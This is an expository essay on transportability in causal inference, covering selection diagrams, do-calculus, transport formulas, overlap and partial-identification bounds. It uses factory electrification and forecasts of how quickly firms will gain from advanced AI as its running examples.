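# Transportability and causal mechanisms: carrying historical evidence to new cases, including advanced AI

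## What it takes to apply past evidence to a case outside the record

A causal effect is transportable if researchers can compute it for a new population by combining evidence from another population with what they can observe in the new one. The term belongs to causal inference, the part of statistics and computer science that deals with cause and effect, but the problem is much older. A doctor has to decide whether a drug that worked in a trial on middle-aged men will work for an eighty-year-old woman, and a forecaster has to decide what the history of earlier technologies implies about a new one.

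Factories took decades to gain from electric motors. Will firms also take decades to gain from advanced AI, meaning systems that can do most cognitive work, including much of AI research? In slides on how AI spreads, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares the organizational changes that firms will have to make to factory electrification. The dates of electrification are fairly well established. American factories began to adopt electricity in the 1880s. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, reports that electricity supplied less than a tenth of manufacturing horsepower in 1900 and almost 80 percent by 1930. The economic historian Paul David (1990) puts the halfway mark at around 1920.

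Economists have proposed several reasons for the delay, and the forecast depends on which of them is right. If factories were waiting for power lines, their history has little bearing on a product that reaches customers over internet connections they already have. If owners kept their steam engines because they had already paid for them, the forecaster has to find out which of firms' existing investments AI would make obsolete. If managers needed years to work out how to rearrange a factory around the new motors, the history is even harder to apply, because a system that does most cognitive work might do some of the rearranging. Damron finds signs of missing power lines, sunk investment and a shortage of capital all at once. David (1989), who drew the parallel between the dynamo and the computer, warned that it would have many limitations if taken very literally.

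### Source, target and mechanism

The cases that supplied the evidence are the source, and the case to which someone wants to apply it is the target. Medical statisticians use the same terms, including Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026), whose *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* reviews ways of using results from one group, such as adults, to draw conclusions about another, such as children. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi (2021) points out in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* that the source and target can also be the same individuals at different times.

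The forecaster wants to carry a causal effect from past cases to a new one. The effect of electric motors on a factory's output is the difference between what the factory would produce with them and what it would produce without them, all else being equal. Nobody can observe both quantities for the same factory at the same time, so researchers estimate the average effect across many factories.

A causal mechanism is the process by which particular causes determine the value of a variable. In a formal model, each mechanism is one equation, and a causal diagram represents all the equations together, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. A simple diagram for the factories has three variables, which are the size of the factory (Z), whether it has electric motors (X) and output per worker (Y). Arrows run from size to both motors and output, and from motors to output. Hünermund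 and Bareinboim (2019), in *Causal Inference and Data-Fusion in Econometrics*, write a model with this structure as z = f_Z(u_Z), x = f_X(z, u_X) and y = f_Y(x, z, u_Y), where each u stands for causes outside the model. The functions can take any form, because the diagram specifies only which variables appear on the right-hand side of each equation.

Leaving an arrow out of a causal diagram is also a claim. Omitting the arrow from output to motors in this diagram means claiming that being productive did not make a factory more likely to electrify. Damron's figures for cotton mills in North Carolina are consistent with both that omission and the arrow from size to motors. Larger mills were more likely to electrify, but a mill's earlier productivity was not detectably related to when it did so.

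An intervention sets a variable from outside the system. The notation do(x) means replacing the equation for x with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged. The chance of high output among factories that happen to have motors, P(y | x), is therefore a different quantity from the chance of high output if someone installed motors in every factory, P(y | do(x)).

A hypothetical example shows how much a simple comparison can overstate a cause's effect. Suppose that half of all factories are large, and that 80 percent of the large ones and 20 percent of the small ones have motors. Among large factories, 70 percent of those with motors and 50 percent of those without have high output. Among small factories, the shares are 40 and 20 percent. Motors add 20 percentage points at either size, so the overall share with high output would be 55 percent if every factory had motors and 35 percent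 if none did. But simply comparing the factories that have motors with those that don't gives shares of 64 and 26 percent, a gap of 38 points. The other 18 points arise because large factories are more likely to have motors and more likely to have high output even without them.

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim supplied much of the formal theory. In *External Validity* (2014), they assume that a mechanism stays the same unless someone explicitly intervenes on it. A researcher comparing two populations has to defend that assumption for each equation, and Pearl and Bareinboim mark the doubtful equations on what they call a selection diagram. If the target merely has more large factories, f_Z has changed and the 20 points still apply. If motors affect output differently there, f_Y has changed and the 20 points apply only to the source.

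A mechanism can also have the same structure in two places but differ in strength. In a toy example from Khosrowi, access to small loans raises household welfare because households invest in durable goods. This mechanism may operate in two countries, but the loans will raise welfare less in the one where households invest less.

### Generalizability and transportability

Statisticians call it generalizability when a result is extended from a sample to the population it came from, and transportability when it is extended to a different population. *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications to Generalize or Transport* (2022) gives the example of a breast cancer trial that admits patients with stage 2 or 3 disease only if their tumors are large enough and test positive for certain hormone receptors. Applying the result to all patients with stage 2 or 3 disease is a generalizability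 problem, because the trial's patients are a subset of that group. It becomes a transportability problem if the patients of interest all fall outside the trial population.

Researchers distinguish generalizability from transportability in more ways than these cases suggest. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, use "transportability" whenever the study population lies at least partly outside the target population. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) uses the term when the target population includes people who were ineligible for the trial. In *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026), the distinction depends on whether the organizers embedded the trial in the target population or sampled it separately. Colnet, Mayer and colleagues (2020),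 in *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies*, compare several definitions and note that both problems lead to the same estimators when the two populations contain the same kinds of people. In much medical work, the choice of term therefore does not affect the calculation.

A forecast about advanced AI based on steam, electricity and computers is a case of transport, because nobody sampled those technologies from a population that also contains advanced AI. The forecast faces a restriction that Degtiar and Rose describe. A researcher who applies results from teaching hospitals to community clinics cannot adjust for the type of facility, because every source case is a teaching hospital and every target case is a community clinic. This violates overlap, the condition that every kind of case in the target also occurs in the source. A forecaster likewise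 cannot adjust for the difference between machines that turn shafts and machines that do cognitive work, so she has to argue that the difference does not change the relevant mechanism.

Degtiar and Rose also note that a study and its target may differ in their people, setting, treatment and how outcomes are measured. Most of the statistical methods handle differences between people and assume there are no others. A forecast from one technology to another, such as from electric motors to AI systems, involves a different treatment, so most of those methods do not cover it.

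### Old policies in new settings, and policies never tried

The economist James Heckman (2008), in *Econometric Causality*, divides policy evaluation into three tasks. The first is to judge a past policy where it ran, such as whether a training scheme raised the wages of the people who attended it. The second, which is harder, is to predict what that scheme would do in another region or decade. The third and most ambitious is to predict the effects of a policy that nobody has ever tried. Heckman calls this a fundamental problem in knowledge, and one that economic policy analysts have to solve daily.

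Internal validity concerns the effects a policy had where it was tried, and external validity concerns the effects it would have elsewhere. Heckman's (2023) lecture slides, *Econometric Causality*, give transportability as another name for external validity. Predicting the effects of a policy that has never been tried requires something more, because there is no measured effect to apply to the new case.

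Forecasts about advanced AI belong with forecasts about untried policies, because no economy has yet had such systems and no study has measured what happens when firms get them. But one could argue that the problem is the easier one of applying a known policy in a new setting. Heckman allows analysts to describe a policy by generic characteristics, such as a tax rate, and to treat it as the same policy when they apply it to new people in a new period. Analysts could similarly describe AI as another general-purpose technology. Such technologies are used across most of the economy, keep improving, prompt further inventions, and require a certain amount of money and reorganization before they pay off.

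That description may be adequate for the AI products that firms buy today, but it fits advanced AI less well. Steam engines and electric motors could not take over the work of reorganizing a firm, or much of the research into better engines and motors. Heckman says in his slides that forecasting interventions with no precedent requires models with new ingredients, and a technology that can do both kinds of work is a large one.

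He proposes opening what he calls the black box by modeling why people chose a treatment and how it acted on them. An analyst may be able to reuse parts of such a model. A study that reports only how much a treatment raised output gives no basis for predicting the effect of another treatment, unless the analyst adds further assumptions.

### What a drug trial has that technology history lacks

It is hard to tell how much of the success of electrified factories was due to electric motors, because the motors, unlike the drug in a drug trial, were not assigned at random. In Damron's data on North Carolina factories outside textiles, furniture and tobacco, output per worker was about 72 percent higher in those with electricity, with industry and year held fixed. Controlling for capital, energy, size and the share of women in the workforce reduces the gap to about 48 percent. When Damron follows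 individual factories over time, the gap is about 25 percent.

One explanation for that decline is that better-run factories were the ones that electrified, so the larger figures include the effect of good management. Damron favors another explanation, that established factories gained less because they could not fully rebuild around the new source of power. Both could be partly true. To separate them, Damron would need a source of nearly random variation in electrification, and none of the candidates was convincing enough to use in the main analysis.

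There are also few cases. Damron has 15,738 observations on those factories, but they all concern one technology in one state. When the question is how long a new technology takes to pay off, each technology is roughly one observation. Economists still argue about the idea of a general-purpose technology, but Damron notes that almost every list includes steam, electricity, and information and communications technology. A statistical comparison of three technologies cannot separate the influence of power lines from that of old buildings or scarce capital. The historian has to examine which firms in each case adopted early and what delayed the others.

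The main difficulty is that nobody has observed the target. Pearl and Bareinboim define an effect as transportable if the causal diagram, experimental and observational data from the source, and observational data from the target together determine it uniquely. In medicine the target data usually exist. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference* applies the results of the CODIACS Vanguard trial to the All of Us cohort, whose health records the researchers can consult. Wang and colleagues were stricter and excluded papers that reported no primary outcomes for the target population, so all 218 methods in their review come from work that already had some results from the target.

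A forecaster of advanced AI has no such records or results. Data on existing systems are a partial substitute. According to Narayanan's slides, 40 percent of American adults use generative AI, but it accounts for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Those figures describe tools that people use for part of a task, so applying them to systems that could do most of the job also requires transporting evidence to a new case.

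How much the missing data matter depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Khosrowi distinguishes between whether an intervention will have some effect in the target, whether the effect will be similar, and how large it will be. Predicting the size of an effect generally requires stronger assumptions than predicting that it will exist. A forecaster can expect some delay before firms gain from advanced AI if one of the old obstacles still operates. To predict a delay of decades, the forecaster must also assume that the obstacle will take about as long to clear as it did for the factories.

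## Selection diagrams and transport formulas

Pearl and Bareinboim's theory applies when researchers have run an experiment in one population and want to know the size of the effect in another, where they can collect data but cannot experiment. In their running example, a researcher wants to apply the results of a randomized trial in Los Angeles to New York City, where people are older on average.

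Suppose, with invented numbers, that the treatment adds 2 points to a health score for young people and 10 points for old people. If 70 percent of people in Los Angeles are young, the average effect there is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 points. If only 40 percent of New Yorkers are young, the average effect in New York should be 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8 points. In symbols, the calculation is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

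where z is the age group, the asterisk marks New York, and the sum runs over all age groups. Pearl and Bareinboim call an expression of this kind a transport formula. It combines experimental results from the source with observations from the target, and it works for averages as well as for probabilities.

Demographers have used the same arithmetic for about a century and call it standardization. It gives the right answer only if the treatment has the same effect on New Yorkers and Angelenos of the same age. Pearl and Bareinboim worked out what a researcher must assume about causes for that to hold, and what to calculate when it doesn't.

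### Marking where two populations may differ

A structural causal model consists of background variables U, the variables V shown in the diagram, a function for each variable in V, and a probability distribution over U. Researchers seldom know the functions or the distribution, but they usually know enough to draw the diagram, in which a dashed two-headed arrow between two variables stands for a hidden cause of both.

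A selection diagram combines the models of two populations that share a causal diagram. It contains every arrow of the shared diagram, plus an arrow from a selection node S_i to a variable V_i wherever the two populations might differ in the function f_i or in the distribution of the background causes U_i. In the age example, one selection node points at age and none points at the health score. By omitting a selection node for the score, the researcher asserts that age and treatment produce the score in the same way in both cities.

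A researcher needs only a suspicion to add a node, so a cautious one could attach a node to every variable. She would then be assuming that the populations share no mechanisms, and she could not use the Los Angeles trial. A node that points at the treatment, however, does not make the trial less useful. New Yorkers may be keener than Angelenos to seek treatment, but that affects who takes it in everyday life, and the trial assigned it at random.

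A selection diagram must represent both populations in one graph with no loops, so it cannot handle a case where X causes Y in one population and Y causes X in the other.

Moving from Los Angeles to New York means changing the value of S, so P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*). Transportability requires the data to determine a single value of P*(y | do(x)) across all models that fit the selection diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim identify two easy cases. An effect is directly transportable if it is the same in both populations. It is trivially transportable if the target's observational data are enough to calculate it without the source experiment.

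### The rules of do-calculus

A researcher finds a transport formula by rewriting the effect step by step using do-calculus, three rules that Pearl published in 1995. Whether a rule applies depends on which paths in the diagram are open. A path is any chain of arrows that links two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Holding a variable on a path fixed usually blocks the path.

The exception is a collider, a variable at which two arrows on the path meet. A collider blocks the path unless it or one of its effects is held fixed. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but someone who knows that at least one coin landed tails, and then learns that the first landed heads, can infer that the second landed tails. If a set of variables blocks every path between Y and Z, then Y and Z are independent given that set, written Y ⊥ Z.

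Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, states the rules for any separate groups of variables X, Y, Z and W:

1. Dropping an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y ⊥ Z given X and W, in the diagram without the arrows into X.
2. Replacing an action with an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if Y ⊥ Z given X and W, in the diagram without the arrows into X or out of Z.
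3. Dropping an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y ⊥ Z given X and W, in the diagram without the arrows into X or into Z. (If some members of Z are causes of W, the arrows into those members stay.)

Rule 1 is ordinary statistical independence in a system where someone has already set X. In rule 2, deleting the arrows out of Z removes Z's influence on Y, so any path still open between them must have another source, such as a common cause. If no path is open, observing Z and setting Z give the same distribution for Y. In rule 3, deleting the arrows into Z leaves only the paths through which Z acts. If these are all blocked, setting Z makes no difference to Y.

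Rule 2 also justifies the comparison of factories in the previous section. With the arrow from motors to output removed, the only path between them runs through factory size, and comparing factories of equal size blocks that path. Since 70 percent of the large factories with motors had high output, 70 percent of all large factories would have high output if someone installed motors in every one.

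By Pearl and Bareinboim's Theorem 1, an effect is transportable if a researcher can use these rules to turn P(y | do(x), s) into an expression in which S appears only in terms that contain no do. This is sufficient because the terms with S describe the target and involve no intervention, so she can estimate them by observing the target. All the other terms, including every term with a do, describe the source, where she has experimental data.

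Hünermund and Bareinboim write out the derivation for the age example:

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s)
= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s) P(z | do(x), s)
= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | s)

The second line splits the population by age. In the third, rule 1 removes s from the first factor, because the only path from the selection node to the health score runs through age. Rule 3 removes do(x) from the second factor, because treatment cannot change anyone's age. Writing P(z | s) as P*(z) then gives the formula behind the figure of 6.8 points.

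The step that uses rule 1 gives a general test. Adjusting for Z is enough if Y is independent of the selection nodes given Z and X after the arrows into X are removed. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set Z that passes this test S-admissible. If such a set consists of pre-treatment characteristics recorded in both studies, the researcher can reweight by Z without an experiment in the target.

Hünermund and Bareinboim apply the test to a real program. Banerjee and colleagues (2007) ran randomized trials in Mumbai and Vadodara that gave schools an extra teacher for children who had fallen behind. The effect on math scores was similar in the two cities, but the effect on language was weaker in Mumbai, where families were wealthier and children already read better. If the cities differ only in income, a researcher can estimate the effect in Mumbai by taking the effect at each income level in Vadodara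 and reweighting by the incomes in Mumbai.

This formula fails if income and test scores share even one hidden cause, such as parents' education. Income would then be a collider between the selection node and the hidden cause, and adjusting for it would open a path from the selection node to the scores. Hünermund and Bareinboim report that no other formula works in that diagram either.

### Language skill in place of age

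Suppose that neither study recorded age but both recorded language skill. Skill doesn't affect the treatment or the health score, but it is correlated with age. Suppose also that 30 percent of young people and 70 percent of old people in Los Angeles are highly skilled, which comes to 42 percent of everyone there. Half of the highly skilled are old, and the treatment adds an average of 6 points among the highly skilled. It adds about 3.2 points among the less skilled, because most of them are young.

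Suppose 54 percent of New Yorkers are highly skilled. Reweighting by skill would give an estimated effect of about 4.7 points. Whether this is close to the actual effect in New York depends on why the cities differ.

One possibility is that the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers simply learn languages more readily. The selection node then points at skill. Since the mix of ages hasn't changed and only age affects how people respond, the effect is still 4.4 points and the researcher should carry it over unchanged:

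P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

In this diagram, skill is a collider on the path between the selection node and age. It blocks that path unless the researcher adjusts for it, and her error comes from doing so.

The other possibility is that New Yorkers are older, as in the original example, and that skill is related to age in the same way in both cities. This also makes 54 percent of New Yorkers highly skilled. But the selection node now points at age, and the true effect is 6.8 points, so carrying over the 4.4 points and reweighting by skill both give the wrong answer.

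Pearl and Bareinboim say that this situation may call for reweighting by skill, but their expression for the skill-specific effects shows why that generally fails. In these numbers, 78 percent of highly skilled people in New York are old, compared with 50 percent in Los Angeles. The two groups therefore respond differently, and the researcher needs data on age.

The rise from 42 to 54 percent looks the same in both situations, so she can choose between 4.4 and 6.8 only if she knows something about how the rise came about. This is why Pearl and Bareinboim describe transportability as a causal notion, not a statistical one.

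### A biomarker on the causal path

Age and language skill are settled before treatment. A biomarker may instead be part of how the treatment works. Suppose a drug raises the level of some substance in the blood, which helps patients recover. In the Los Angeles trial, 60 percent of treated patients with a high level recover and 20 percent of those with a low level do. The drug produces a high level in half of the patients, so 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40 percent recover. In New York, 80 percent of the people who take the drug have a high level. If the cities differ only in how the substance responds to the drug, the recovery rate in New York would be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 52 percent if everyone took it. The formula is

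P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

The weights are the biomarker levels among New Yorkers who take the drug, P*(z | x), whereas the age formula used the distribution across the whole city, P*(z). If a quarter of New Yorkers take the drug and 40 percent of the rest have a high level without it, then half of all New Yorkers have a high level. Reweighting by that citywide share would give a recovery rate of 40 percent, wrongly suggesting that the drug works no better in New York than in Los Angeles. To get the drug's effect, the researcher repeats the calculation for people who don't take it and subtracts the result.

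The derivation again splits the effect according to Z, into the factors P*(y | do(x), z) and P*(z | do(x)). By Rule 1, the first factor equals its Los Angeles counterpart. By Rule 2, the second equals P*(z | x) if nothing hidden affects both who takes the drug and the level of the biomarker. If richer New Yorkers take the drug more often and also have higher levels because of their diet, the 80 percent overstates what the drug does. The researcher would then have to run an experiment in New York, but only to measure the biomarker, which may be much quicker than waiting to see who recovers.

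The same diagram fits differences in how well people carry out a program. Hünermund and Bareinboim give the example of development pilot projects, which often employ unusually well-qualified officials. A national program could not find enough such officials. They also mention that results from advertising experiments on desktop computers may not hold on phones, because people see the advertisements more or less often on phones.

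In *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019) knew of no published study that made a persuasive case for transporting an effect by adjusting for a variable that the treatment had changed.

### When the rules find no formula

A researcher who applies the rules of do-calculus without finding a transport formula may have missed a step. In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) gave an algorithm that determines whether a formula exists. They also proved that do-calculus is complete for this problem, so if no sequence of rules leads to a transport formula, none exists without further assumptions.

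The sID algorithm breaks the effect into pieces. For each piece, it checks whether the source experiment determines that piece directly and, if not, whether observations in the target do. If both checks fail, it stops and returns the part of the diagram responsible. That part always contains an s-hedge, a particular arrangement of hidden common causes and selection nodes.

The smallest diagram with no transport formula has a treatment X, an outcome Y, a hidden common cause of the two and a selection node pointing at Y. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that no formula exists by constructing two models that produce the same available data but different effects in the target population. In both models, a hidden coin toss determines whether each person takes the treatment, unless an experimenter assigns it. In the source population, the outcome occurs exactly when a person's treatment differs from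 the one the coin toss selected. It therefore never occurs without an experimenter, and occurs half the time when an experimenter assigns the treatment.

In the target, researchers observe that the outcome always occurs. One explanation is that the mechanism has reversed, so the outcome now occurs when the treatment and the coin agree. Another is that everyone in the target gets the outcome regardless of the treatment and the coin. Treating the whole target population would produce the outcome in half of them under the first explanation and in all of them under the second. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two explanations, because both already fit the source experiment and every observation in either population.

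A change in the outcome's mechanism blocks transport when a hidden common cause also affects treatment and outcome. Without that hidden cause, P*(y | do(x)) would equal P*(y | x), so the effect could be estimated from the target's own records. A researcher facing both problems can add assumptions about the form of the functions, for example that the treatment never hurts anyone, or can settle for bounds, a range of effects that the evidence allows.

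When a formula does exist, it also shows which data are worth collecting. One of Pearl and Bareinboim's larger diagrams has two selection nodes and several intermediate variables, and its formula is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) Σ_w P*(z | w) Σ_t P(w | do(x), t) P*(t)

Only P*(z | w) and P*(t) have to come from the target. Two of the variables in the diagram do not appear in the formula, so neither study has to measure them.

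The completeness guarantee assumes that the diagram is correct. If the researcher has left out a selection node that belongs there, the algorithm can return a wrong formula.

### Combining several sources

When researchers have trials from several places, they usually combine them by meta-analysis, which takes a weighted average of the results. Pearl complained in his 2012 lecture that this meant "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas." If the trial populations differ from the target in different ways, the average may not match the effect in the target or in any other population.

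Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects*, show that a researcher can sometimes do better by taking a different piece of the mechanism from each trial. Their example again involves a drug, a biomarker and survival. In the first trial, the drug changes the biomarker as it does in the target, but survival at a given biomarker level may differ. In the second, survival depends on the biomarker as it does in the target, but the drug may change the biomarker differently. Because of hidden causes, the researcher can't learn either missing piece from observations of the target.

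The two trials together give the effect in the target, though neither does alone. For example, the first trial might find that 80 percent of treated patients reach a high level, and the second that treated patients survive at rates of 60 percent with a high level and 20 percent with a low one. Then 52 percent of treated patients in the target would survive, which need not match the survival rate in either trial. Do-calculus is complete for this problem too, so a researcher can determine whether any combination of her sources is enough to give the effect in the target.

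A study that cannot give the target effect by itself may still be useful. In the lecture, Pearl describes an observational study from a population whose distribution of Z differs from the target's. The population shares other mechanisms with the target, and pooling the data on those mechanisms makes the estimates from better-matched studies more precise.

### Weighting, regression and overlap

A transport formula is written in terms of whole distributions, but researchers have only samples, so they have to estimate it. Huitfeldt and colleagues compare the main ways of estimating a formula like the one for age. One is outcome regression, in which the researcher uses the trial to predict the outcome with and without treatment for each kind of person, then averages those predictions over the people in the target.

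The other is weighting, in which she leaves the recorded outcomes as they are and counts some participants more heavily. In the Los Angeles trial, each old participant would count as 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 people and each young one as 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 0.57. The young contribute 0.8 points to the average effect and the old contribute 6, which again makes 6.8.

With a dozen characteristics instead of one, the researcher can no longer read the weights off a table. She fits a model of the probability that a person with given characteristics would be in the study, and weights each participant by the inverse of that probability. If the target consists only of people outside the study, she uses the inverse of the odds instead. Errors in this model bias the weighted estimate, and errors in the outcome model bias the regression estimate. Some estimators use both models and need only one to be right.

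Both methods depend on overlap between the trial and the target. The formula uses P(y | do(x), z) at every value of z that occurs in the target, but the trial can provide it only for values that occur among its participants. If the trial enrolled nobody over 80, that group's probability of being in the study is zero, and weighting would require dividing by zero. Regression would still produce an estimate for them, but only by extrapolating from younger people. The trial can include kinds of people whom the target lacks, because they get a weight of zero.

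Near-failures of overlap are more common and harder to notice. If only 10 of 1,000 participants in the Los Angeles trial had been old, each would have to stand for 60 people, and together they would carry 60 percent of the total weight. Unusual outcomes in just one or two of them would move the estimate for New York by several points.

The selection diagram does not show any of this, because its arrows represent which variables depend on which, not which values occur. An effect can therefore be transportable according to the diagram and still be impossible to estimate.

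### Does the diagram assume what is in doubt?

When a researcher leaves out the selection node on the outcome, she assumes that the outcome's mechanism is the same in both populations. People often disagree about whether it is. If someone doubts that a result from Los Angeles holds in New York, a proof that assumes the mechanism is the same in both cities will not persuade them.

Pearl and Bareinboim accept that their diagrams require more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram, since the researcher has to understand two populations instead of one. They reply that anyone who applies a result elsewhere makes such assumptions, and that most people do so without saying which. The older literature on external validity consists largely of lists of "threats", or things that could go wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim suggest that researchers prefer these lists because listing threats looks prudent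 while stating an assumption invites criticism, so they "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private." In a selection diagram, leaving out a selection node publicly assumes that a mechanism is the same in both populations. A critic can give a reason why the mechanism might differ, add the node, and check whether the formula still holds.

This is a good answer to the charge of hiding something, but it gives no reason to believe the assumption. Evidence for a shared mechanism has to come from elsewhere, and collecting it may require so much knowledge of the target that the source becomes unnecessary. This related problem is known as the extrapolator's circle.

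Data can sometimes provide evidence against the assumption. Huitfeldt and colleagues show that if Z accounts for all the relevant differences between two populations, and nothing hidden affects both treatment and outcome in either one, then people with the same Z and the same treatment should have the same distribution of outcomes in both. A clear difference between untreated people with the same Z in two trials, for example, would show that at least one of these conditions fails. But the check requires outcome data from both populations, so it can't be used for a target that nobody has observed.

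Huitfeldt and colleagues object instead that Pearl and Bareinboim's test is too strict, because a researcher has to account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations, including causes that have nothing to do with the treatment. They imagine a trial which finds that homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. If the target population differs in some unmeasured cause of heart disease, such as diet, the researcher cannot transport the finding, even though few doctors would expect diet to change whether homeopathy works. Clinical researchers usually make the weaker assumption that some measure, such as the ratio of risks with and without treatment, is the same in similar patients. They then need data only on whatever changes that ratio.

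In *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, Pearl (2019) went through the same authors' examples and disagreed that selection diagrams were unhelpful. Pearl and Bareinboim had described their results as a worst-case analysis, because a diagram allows every variable to alter the effect of every other. A researcher who is willing to rule out some of these interactions can transport more results. In the homeopathy case, if she believes that the remedy does nothing for anyone, she can remove the arrow from treatment to outcome, and the effect is then zero in every population, whatever people eat. The trial alone doesn't establish this, because the average effect would also be zero if the remedy helped some patients and harmed as many others. Her confidence comes from her knowledge of chemistry, which she encodes in the diagram.

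Other statisticians doubt that the theory adds much to what they already had. *Examples of the use of hierarchical modeling to generalize to new settings* (2012), on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, includes Bareinboim's challenge to show how hierarchical modeling would handle a simple generalization problem. Hierarchical modeling estimates an effect for each group while pulling the estimates toward a common average. Gelman's later review, *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie*, rejects the claim that such problems had looked hopeless before Pearl. Statisticians had long used regression models in which effects vary between groups, along with poststratification, which reweights a sample to match a population.

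Gelman is right about the age example, where poststratification gives 6.8 points without a diagram. In the language example, the same procedure gives 4.7 points whether the true figure is 4.4 or 6.8. A statistician who thought about why skill differs between the cities would avoid this mistake, but she would be using the information that a selection diagram records. Gelman agrees that statisticians think too little about where their assumptions come from.

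Gelman's other, more fundamental objection is that in the problems he has worked on, everything is connected to everything else, so there is no simple structure to find. He made this point in reply to a reader who asked about learning causal diagrams from data. The positive results in transportability theory all depend on missing arrows. If every mechanism in a social system responds at least slightly to every difference between two places, a scrupulous researcher will attach selection nodes everywhere, and the algorithm will report that she can learn nothing from the source. To get a formula, she has to treat small influences as zero. The diagram cannot show how small they are, because it uses the same arrow for negligible and overwhelming effects.

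## What can be concluded when no transport formula exists or the target has no data

A researcher may be unable to calculate an effect in the target for several reasons. There may be no formula, as when a hidden cause affects both treatment and outcome and the outcome's mechanism may have changed. A formula may exist, but the target includes kinds of cases that the source never had, such as people over 80, so overlap fails. The formula may need observations from the target that nobody has made. Or the target's causal diagram may contain arrows or variables that the source's lacked, which violates the assumption in Pearl and Bareinboim's definition that the two populations share a diagram.

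These problems have different remedies. A new trial could enroll people over 80, and a census could supply the ages of New Yorkers, but neither would help with a hidden cause. A forecast about advanced AI has to deal with at least a new kind of case and a lack of data from the target.

In all of these situations the researcher has no single number to report, but she can often report a range.

### Bounds when some of the target is new

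Suppose 60 percent of the cases in a target resemble cases in the source, where 30 percent succeeded, and the other 40 percent are of a new kind. If similar cases turn out the same way in both places, the familiar cases contribute 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 to the target's success rate. The new cases add nothing if they all fail and 0.4 if they all succeed, so the target's success rate is between 0.18 and 0.58.

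The width of that range equals the share of new cases, so a bigger study of the source would not narrow it, but an assumption about the new cases would. If they succeed at least as often as the familiar ones, their success rate is at least 30 percent, and the range becomes 0.30 to 0.58. The researcher has to defend this assumption with what she knows about the new cases, because the source contains none of them. If every case in the target is new and she makes no such assumption, the range is 0 to 1, and the source adds no information. The same is true for a forecaster who thinks that advanced AI has nothing relevant in common with earlier technologies.

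Bounds on an effect are wider than bounds on a rate, because an effect is the difference between two rates. Suppose that the 30 percent applies to treated cases in the source and that 20 percent of untreated cases succeed. The treatment adds 10 percentage points among the familiar cases, which contributes 6 points to the average effect in the target. Among the new cases, it could change the success rate by anything from −100 to +100 points, which contributes between −40 and +40 points. The average effect is therefore between −34 and +46 points, so the researcher can't tell whether the treatment helps. If she can argue that it never harms the new cases, the range shrinks to between 6 and 46 points, and she knows that the treatment helps on average, though she still knows little about how much.

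All of this assumes that she knows what share of the target is new cases, but without target data she has to guess that too. If she believes only that the share is between 20 and 60 percent, the success rate could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.72.

A range can be informative even with no data from the target. In the age example, the treatment adds 2 points for young people and 10 for old people. If age is the only relevant difference, a researcher who knows nothing about the ages of New Yorkers can still conclude that the average effect there is between 2 and 10 points, so the treatment helps on average. If she is also confident that between 30 and 50 percent of New Yorkers are young, the range narrows to between 6 and 7.6 points.

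### Searching all the models that fit

Hidden causes make it harder to see which values are possible. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) developed a general way to find out. They consider every set of models that fits both the selection diagram and the source data, and look for the ones that give the largest and smallest values in the target.

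This search is possible because hidden causes can affect treatment and outcome in only a limited number of ways. If both are yes-or-no variables, a person can respond in four ways: the outcome always occurs, never occurs, occurs only with treatment, or occurs only without it. Hidden causes, however complicated, only determine which of these four types a person belongs to and whether the person takes the treatment, so there are eight kinds of people. A computer can search through all the possible shares of the eight kinds in each population, keeping those that reproduce the data and that agree wherever the populations share a mechanism. The resulting bounds are tight, meaning that no narrower range is guaranteed to contain the true value under the same assumptions. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues use neural networks to represent the mechanisms.

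The same reasoning applies to the smallest diagram with no transport formula, where a hidden coin toss decided who took the treatment and everyone in the target had the outcome. Half of the people took the treatment and had the outcome, so they would still have it if everyone were treated. The other half had the outcome without treatment, and the data don't show what treatment would do to them. Therefore, between 50 and 100 percent of the population would have the outcome if everyone were treated. The two explanations in the previous section give the ends of this range.

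*On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) calls an effect partially transportable if the available experiments and the diagram confine it to a range strictly inside 0 to 1. Jalaldoust and colleagues require only an upper bound, because they want to know how badly a classifier (a program that assigns labels to cases) might perform where nobody has tested it.

Good performance in the source populations is a poor guide to performance in the target. In one simulation, a classifier had error rates of 1 and 4 percent in two source populations. It relied partly on a feature whose mechanism could change, and its error rate was 90 percent in the worst target that fitted the assumptions. A second classifier used only the observed direct causes of the label and had an error rate of 20 percent in every population. The best of the three used a single consequence of the label, produced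 by a mechanism that all the populations shared, and its error rate was about 5 percent even in the worst target.

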